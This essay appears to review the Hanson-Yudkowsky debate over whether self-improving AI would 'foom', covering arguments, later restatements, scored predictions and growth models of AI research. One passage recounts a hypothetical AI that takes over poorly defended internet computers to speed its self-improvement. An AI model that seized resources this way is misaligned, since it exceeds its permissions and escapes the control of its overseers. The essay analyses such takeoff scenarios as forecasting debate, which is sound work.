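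Hanson had attacked an earlier version of the timescale argument on 4 December, in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that in nearly all of them demand grows either very slowly or very fast. The company loses a million dollars in the slow models and makes billions in the fast ones, so it calls itself a great investment even at a 0.1% chance of success. Investors would be right to doubt this, because very few million-dollar investments return billions, however many models allow for it.

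Yudkowsky replied that most AIs would not take off either, but that Microsoft and Google had, so no universal law prevents it. Hanson said he had never claimed that nothing explodes, only that we learn little about whether an explosion will happen by finding models that contain one. Hanson's reply is a good answer to the antiprediction, but it doesn't settle how rare explosions would be among AIs that can redesign themselves.

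The mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also weakens the idea that growth must either stall or explode. The paper describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, successive doublings might take 18, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, with the nth taking 18/n months. Growth keeps speeding up, and could still be dangerously fast, but the doubling times add up to an unlimited total. In Yudkowsky's chip model, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total is finite.

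### What the separate arguments have in common

A demand for one argument can expose a premise that several arguments share. Suppose there are three independent routes to a foom, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%

Now suppose all three routes need the same premise, which has a 10% chance of being true. The chance that at least one route works then cannot exceed 10%, however many routes there are. If each route also has a 10% chance of working when the premise is true, that chance falls to 0.1 × 0.271, or about 2.7%. If the premise were 90% likely, the limit would hardly matter and the extra routes would be worth having.

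Dawes's murder case also has a shared premise. The three motives the prosecutor proposes all depend on the defendant having been able to commit the murder, so a good alibi would defeat all three.

Yudkowsky's first two slogans appear to share the premise that a project can find large improvements quickly. Computers doing research will not cause a foom if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the computers' speed. The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that small changes to a brain can have large effects, but a project would still have to find the right changes, and evolution took millions of years to do so.

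The third slogan looks more independent, since an AI can get more hardware without a new idea. Yudkowsky had described such a case on 2 December in *Hard Takeoff*. An AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned improvements will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a large number of computers. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but that cuts fifty years to five, and each later improvement then runs on all the new hardware. Yudkowsky said this would not work for an AI that was "just stupid", only for one already improving itself slowly. The hardware route therefore also depends on the AI finding further improvements, though it can find them more slowly at first. A reader questioned the slogan, pointing out that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as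 large as ours and elephants have much larger ones.

None of the slogans explains why only one project would benefit. All three could be true while many firms improved their AIs together, which would be a global takeoff. Very fast growth could turn a short head start into a large lead, but this effect would be much weaker if the foom took two years. Whichever slogan is true, the case for a local foom therefore also needs Yudkowsky's argument that AIs would find it hard to share what they learned.

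Later critics made a broader version of this complaint. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* lists premises that must all hold for a donation to Yudkowsky's institute to be worthwhile, and calls the case "strongly conjunctive". But a commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011) observed that anyone can rewrite such a claim as either a conjunction or a disjunction. The label can't settle the question unless someone also lists the premises and says which ones each argument needs.

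Such a list would also have helped outsiders check the case. In the comments on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, one reader complained that the series was "not converging on either a central thesis or central questions", and another that keeping up with it was a full-time job. A reader named Phil thought Yudkowsky kept treating arguments that a foom was possible as if they showed it was inevitable. Two days later, Yudkowsky wondered whether the whole theory was "simply too large to be communicated to casual students". He may have been right, but readers who can't keep the whole theory in mind can't tell whether a later post fills a gap left by an earlier one, and the series' length may impress them more than it should.

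*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* offers some support for the suspicion that there were gaps. It argues that high confidence in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s because proponents had not yet addressed many counterarguments. When people later published arguments for a slow takeoff, a number of readers moved towards that view.

It is therefore reasonable to ask for one statement of the case if it may include several lines of argument, but not to ask for only one line of argument. A person can have good reasons for a conclusion even if no single reason is enough.

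### Vetted abstractions

Yudkowsky said that antipredictions backed by several simple arguments made him "slightly less nervous about departing the rails of vetted abstractions". The phrase refers to Hanson's standard for concepts about the future, which he had explained on 3 December in *Test Near, Apply Far*. Hanson argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them where evidence is plentiful before using them where it is scarce. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the method should test it on many similar questions with answers due soon.

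Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts testable before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence "to do a decent job". This is a serious limit on the standard, because Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would be a break of the same kind. But it doesn't show that an untested concept would have done better, since those observers could have invented many theories about what came next and would have had no way to pick the right one.

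Yudkowsky's more damaging objection was that a concept can fit all the past evidence and still be the wrong one to extend. His chip model relied on this. The record of Moore's law fits a doubling every eighteen months of researchers' thinking time as well as it fits a doubling every eighteen calendar months. Decades of testing on human researchers can't show which measure to use once the researchers think faster.

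Yudkowsky also criticized a model from growth economics in which people create ideas by combining old ones three at a time. A hundred ideas give 161,700 possible combinations, so the supply of ideas soon exceeds the number of people available to explore them. He pointed out that the model's forecasts depend only on this surplus, so data that fit the model don't confirm its account of where ideas come from. Hanson asked whether this was supposed to show that the whole field was useless, or that Yudkowsky's own concepts were just as good. Hanson thought decades of testing gave growth theory an advantage even if nobody had verified every part of it.

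When Yudkowsky asked for a vetted model of research by machines, Hanson offered his own paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He called it early and crude, but it used one of the simplest standard growth models. Yudkowsky objected that it contained no minds faster than human ones. He asked how many new assumptions a model could add before it stopped being vetted, and whether Hanson could state the rule "aloud for all to hear". Without a stated rule, Yudkowsky suspected, Hanson would apply "unvetted" only to models whose conclusions he disliked.

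Hanson answered that economists' simplest models treat labor as one total quantity, combining the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. This explains why he considered his model standard, but it takes for granted a point in dispute, because Yudkowsky denied, as he did again on 8 December, that more researchers are equivalent to faster ones. Yudkowsky argued that a lab with chips a hundred times faster could run more researchers, faster ones or a mixture, so it must gain at least as much as it would from the extra speed alone. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably let research depend on workers' speed in a different way.

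The charge that Hanson applied his standard unevenly is therefore partly fair. Economists had tested parts of his model, but nobody had tested them on an economy of machines, and he never said how far a model could depart from experience and still count as vetted. His standard is more useful as a reason to lower confidence in an idea than as a rule for excluding it. He used it somewhat this way himself, since he gave foom a small chance and still wanted people to work on it.

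Yudkowsky thought the rule excluded his subject in advance. He wrote on 8 December that if Hanson rejected every possibility involving redesigned minds as unvetted by experience, "it doesn't leave me with much to talk about". Hanson replied that he had also given more detailed reasons for finding Yudkowsky's model unsatisfactory. Yudkowsky had no problem with those, but said he could not engage with "insufficiently vetted" without asking members of the profession which parts of a model they considered vetted, and by what evidence.

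## How the argument was restated after 2011 and what AI progress has shown

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated locality in person for ninety minutes in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against.

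At the 2011 Jane Street debate, the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Both lost votes, Hanson seven and Yudkowsky thirteen. Twenty fewer people took a side at the end, and Hanson told them they should be undecided. The moderator calls the count "highly unscientific" in the transcript, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. Hanson thought the result probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such votes.

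### A question about undiscovered insights

A few days later, in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that the "key issue" in the dispute was how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general were. He later used the term "lumpiness" for the extent to which progress comes from a few large insights rather than many small ones.

On this account, a foom requires that many such insights remain undiscovered and that ordinary humans can't use them because doing so takes a rebuilt brain. A research team finds one and builds it into an AI. The AI then searches for the next insight more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even if those teams share their results. It rebuilds itself and repeats the process until it thinks so well that it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world within a few weeks.

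Hanson excluded the advantages of silicon and self-modifiable code because every competing AI team has them. That removes much of what Yudkowsky had relied on in 2008, such as the speed of transistors compared with neurons. The exclusion makes sense for explaining where a lead comes from, but a shared advantage can still widen an existing lead.

The strongest of the six reasons Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky was that humans have completely dominated chimpanzees. Hanson explained this dominance by culture. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wider ranges gave humans more use for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, so the first species past that threshold can leave its relatives far behind without a much better brain. Latecomers to farming and industry still made big gains, but chimpanzees couldn't copy humans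 well enough to do the same.

Hanson's explanation weakens the comparison with AI, because an AI that learns from human writing starts with the benefit of culture and doesn't need to cross that threshold itself. But it also implies that a modest change to a brain once gave a single species control of the planet. There could be another threshold above the human level, and explaining how humans crossed the last one doesn't rule that out.

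Yudkowsky's other reasons were weaker. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which he took as a sign of a common cause. Hanson answered that brain chemistry, or clever people having children together, could produce the same pattern. In his closing statement, Yudkowsky himself called the evidence from test scores "pretty weak". He also pointed out that a chimpanzee cannot work as a scientist, and Hanson replied that most animals refuse human orders even when they are smart enough to understand them.

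To support his view, Hanson cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He thought most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously", and that the biggest recent ones came mostly from getting better at combining many small contributions. He also noted that Doug Lenat, who built the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, had concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of content and went on to start Cyc.

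### Yudkowsky's fullest answer

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) addressed a broader question than Hanson's, the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This means how much a mind improves when it uses its thinking to get larger, faster or better-designed brains, and whether repeating this keeps producing gains.

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky described three possible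 futures in these terms. AI self-improvement might fizzle out, it might raise the growth of the whole economy (roughly Hanson's view), or it might explode because an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

He called his chimpanzee argument of 2008 "the core idea behind my belief" that the returns are large. The argument was that natural selection had kept improving the brains of human ancestors without running into diminishing returns. He now had better support for it.

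Some of the support came from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a better neural design had let a smaller brain do the same thinking, and extra thinking had been of little use, evolution would have shrunk the brain and left more energy for the rest of the body. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better designs made extra brain tissue more useful.

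Yudkowsky also answered the objection that improvements to the brain may have become harder to find while stronger selection for intelligence hid the slowdown. If a mutation raises its carriers' fitness by a small fraction s, its chance of spreading through the whole species is about 2s, and the time it takes is proportional to 1/s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of spreading, while one with a 0.1% advantage has about a 0.2% chance and takes ten times as long. If each improvement to the brain had brought much smaller benefits than the last, evolution would almost have stopped.

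This argument limits how far the benefits to survival and reproduction can have fallen, but those benefits are not quite the same as gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted that the two can differ, for example if everyone tries to mate with whoever seems slightly smartest. Hanson's account of culture suggests they could also differ because, as the stock of knowledge grows, a slightly better learner may gain much more from it, even if making brains better at learning has become harder.

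Yudkowsky thought that an AI could outdo humanity without matching all of its brainpower. Counting every neuron and synapse gives about 10²⁶ operations a second for the human species, but most people are not scientists, scientists duplicate each other's learning, and human brains use their computing power inefficiently on many tasks. He concluded that the effective total "may well be within easy range" of what a moderately well-funded project could buy.

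His case for a local takeoff depended mostly on the size of the returns. If they were large enough, a project with a seven-day lead could become far more technologically advanced than its competitors and then restrict them. He made one notable concession to Hanson. Open-source chess programs had sped up progress by sharing algorithms, and this shifted him "significantly" toward thinking that a world of many interacting AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

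He did not know how capable an AI must be before a foom can start, but guessed that the threshold was well above a program that optimizes other programs and well below a fast, parallel copy of the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought the period of self-improvement before superintelligence might last years or seconds. He proposed that somebody write each side's position as a set of growth curves, state which historical facts rule out which curves, and compare them in one model. He expected such a model to favor a foom, but he did not build one.

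### Hanson asks again

Yudkowsky complained in 2012 that people argued about AI by picking a favorite comparison and refusing to leave it. For Hanson, he wrote, the "one true analogy" was to the industrial and farming revolutions. Hanson denied this in *Foom Debate, Again*, a February 2013 post reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky. He called past jumps in growth a "useful, if weak" guide. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor. But dozens of factors had come and gone with only three such jumps, so he thought one more was unlikely to produce a foom unless there was some reason to think it unusually powerful.

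Yudkowsky argued that all earlier growth had come from brains that could not rebuild themselves. Hanson's count supports a low initial estimate, but it can't be used to tell in advance which new factor will be the rare exception.

Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 after reading *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He complained that Bostrom assumed without argument that a foom was likely enough to be worth analyzing. The rest of the world is already trying its best to innovate, so Hanson asked what would let one small project do it faster than everyone else put together. Better software may help to make more software, but that is true outside the project as well as inside it. Hanson thought that a broadly capable mind needs thousands of good modules. He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" by himself,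 and ended by asking what he was missing.

Hanson also wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". He and Yudkowsky had earlier agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within one century, but Hanson thought brain emulations were the likelier route. One exasperated reader of the debate thought the two had mainly talked past each other and never found their core disagreement.

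### Scoring the predictions

In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn searched the book for predictions that later events could test, and published the results in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The blogger concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. He had called most of it bogus, while Hanson thought it promising and expected AIs to use its hand-entered facts well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing without needing Cyc. So far, events also favor Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would come before ems. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thought this made Hanson's position less relevant and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had replaced him as the main defender of gradual change.

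Hanson's view has held up better than Yudkowsky's on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Modern deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network. By 1a3orn's account, the computing power behind machine-learning projects then doubled every six months until 2020, which is sixteen doublings, or a factor of about 65,000. Yudkowsky later said that AI needed so much computing power because of researchers' limitations rather than a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, and an AI might one day find a method that needs far less. But the evidence so far counts against a takeoff that starts with a small project in a basement.

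1a3orn also sided with Hanson on whether AIs would share improvements, which Yudkowsky had doubted. AI designs had converged, as Hanson predicted, and by 2023 most leading systems were transformers, a type of neural network. The same improvement to transformers could help with language, speech and images.

A commenter objected that two language models still can't exchange what they have learned, except by one training on the other's output, and that developers mostly retrain new systems from scratch. The objection is fair about learned knowledge, but a rival can catch up without reading the leader's internal concepts, by copying the method and training its own model. Hanson's correct prediction that methods would be shared therefore matters more to whether a takeoff would be local than the limits on sharing learned knowledge do.

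It was harder to judge who was right about the importance of human knowledge. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and surpassed the best earlier programs. Yudkowsky considered this strong evidence for his side, but Hanson thought it very weak evidence because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Language models are far more general, and their developers train them on a large fraction of everything people have written.

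Yudkowsky disagreed with this kind of verdict. In 2021 he claimed to have done better than Hanson, and said that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended in 2008. He thought Hanson's views did not allow for something like GPT-3, a simple architecture that could handle many kinds of task. He also recalled arguing that humans design cars without a special brain region for it, but 1a3orn searched the book and could not find the argument. Hanson did emphasize separate modules, so the generality of language models does count against him. It doesn't show that one project will outgrow the others, because people improved these systems by adding chips, data and many refinements.

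Another commenter credited Yudkowsky with being right about short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson with being right about computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This division of credit is probably more useful than 1a3orn's.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

None of these predictions tested Yudkowsky's main claim, since people were still doing the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, modeled what would happen once an AI could replace a human researcher completely. They held the number of chips fixed, which is close to Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that doesn't wait for new factories. Their equation for the quality of a firm's algorithms, A, is

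dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here θ is a constant, and F is the research effort that the firm gets from computing power for experiments, K, and cognitive labor, L. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the firm run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises with A, and the added labor helps improve A further.

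The outcome depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough planning can make up for scarce computing power, and growth becomes explosive if φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, the shortage of experiments caps research effort, and growth is explosive only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion.

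An example, which is not theirs, shows how much σ matters. If K and L have equal weight, K stays at 1, and L rises from 1 to 1,000, research effort rises about 266-fold when σ is 2 but doesn't quite double when σ is ½.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the hiring and computing choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, a value at which thinking easily replaces computing power, so an explosion is possible. A second model counted how many experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest models, which take more computing power every year. It gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero means that extra thinking is almost useless without more experiments, which nearly rules out an explosion.

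The data can't settle which model is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Even if σ were reliably shown to be above 1, φ and λ would still have to be measured. Progress could also be fast even if their condition isn't met, since growth can be very fast without accelerating forever.

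Knowing how much of the research AIs can do would not settle the matter either. Suppose a firm's AI agents can do a quarter of its research tasks without help, and later half. If the agents do their share instantly, people are left with three-quarters of the work at first and half later, so research goes from 1.3 times to twice its speed without agents. Waiting for experiments would make the real effect smaller. These figures concern L in the equation and give no information about σ or φ.

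### Whether one project could pull away

Faster research would produce a local takeoff only if one firm kept most of the benefit. The transformer is a useful test of lumpiness because it was about as large an architectural insight as the field has produced in recent years, but Google's researchers published it in 2017 and their competitors built on it. A large insight gives its discoverer a lasting lead only if others can't copy it or find it for themselves.

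That happened when people did the research and often published it. Whitfill and Wu assume that AIs contributed no research labor before 2025, and 1a3orn's scoring also covers the period before AIs contributed much. Evidence from those years supports Hanson's account of how the AI industry normally develops, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI that improves itself inside one company, which has strong reasons to keep the improvements secret. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

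Whether he is right depends partly on the shape of the growth. Suppose two firms follow the same path, one a month behind the other. Under steady exponential growth, the ratio of their abilities would stay constant. If each doubling of ability instead takes half as long as the one before, the ratio grows. If the first doubling takes a year, for example, the whole series would finish in two years. The leader would be about 4% ahead at the start, twice as capable as its rival a month before the end, and eleven times as capable three days before the end.

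Close competition between laboratories today therefore doesn't rule out a sudden lead later. But the example assumes that the second firm learns nothing from the first for two years, and a single stolen copy of the leader's model would close the gap at once. If experiments limit the pace of progress, the doublings don't keep getting shorter, and the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips.
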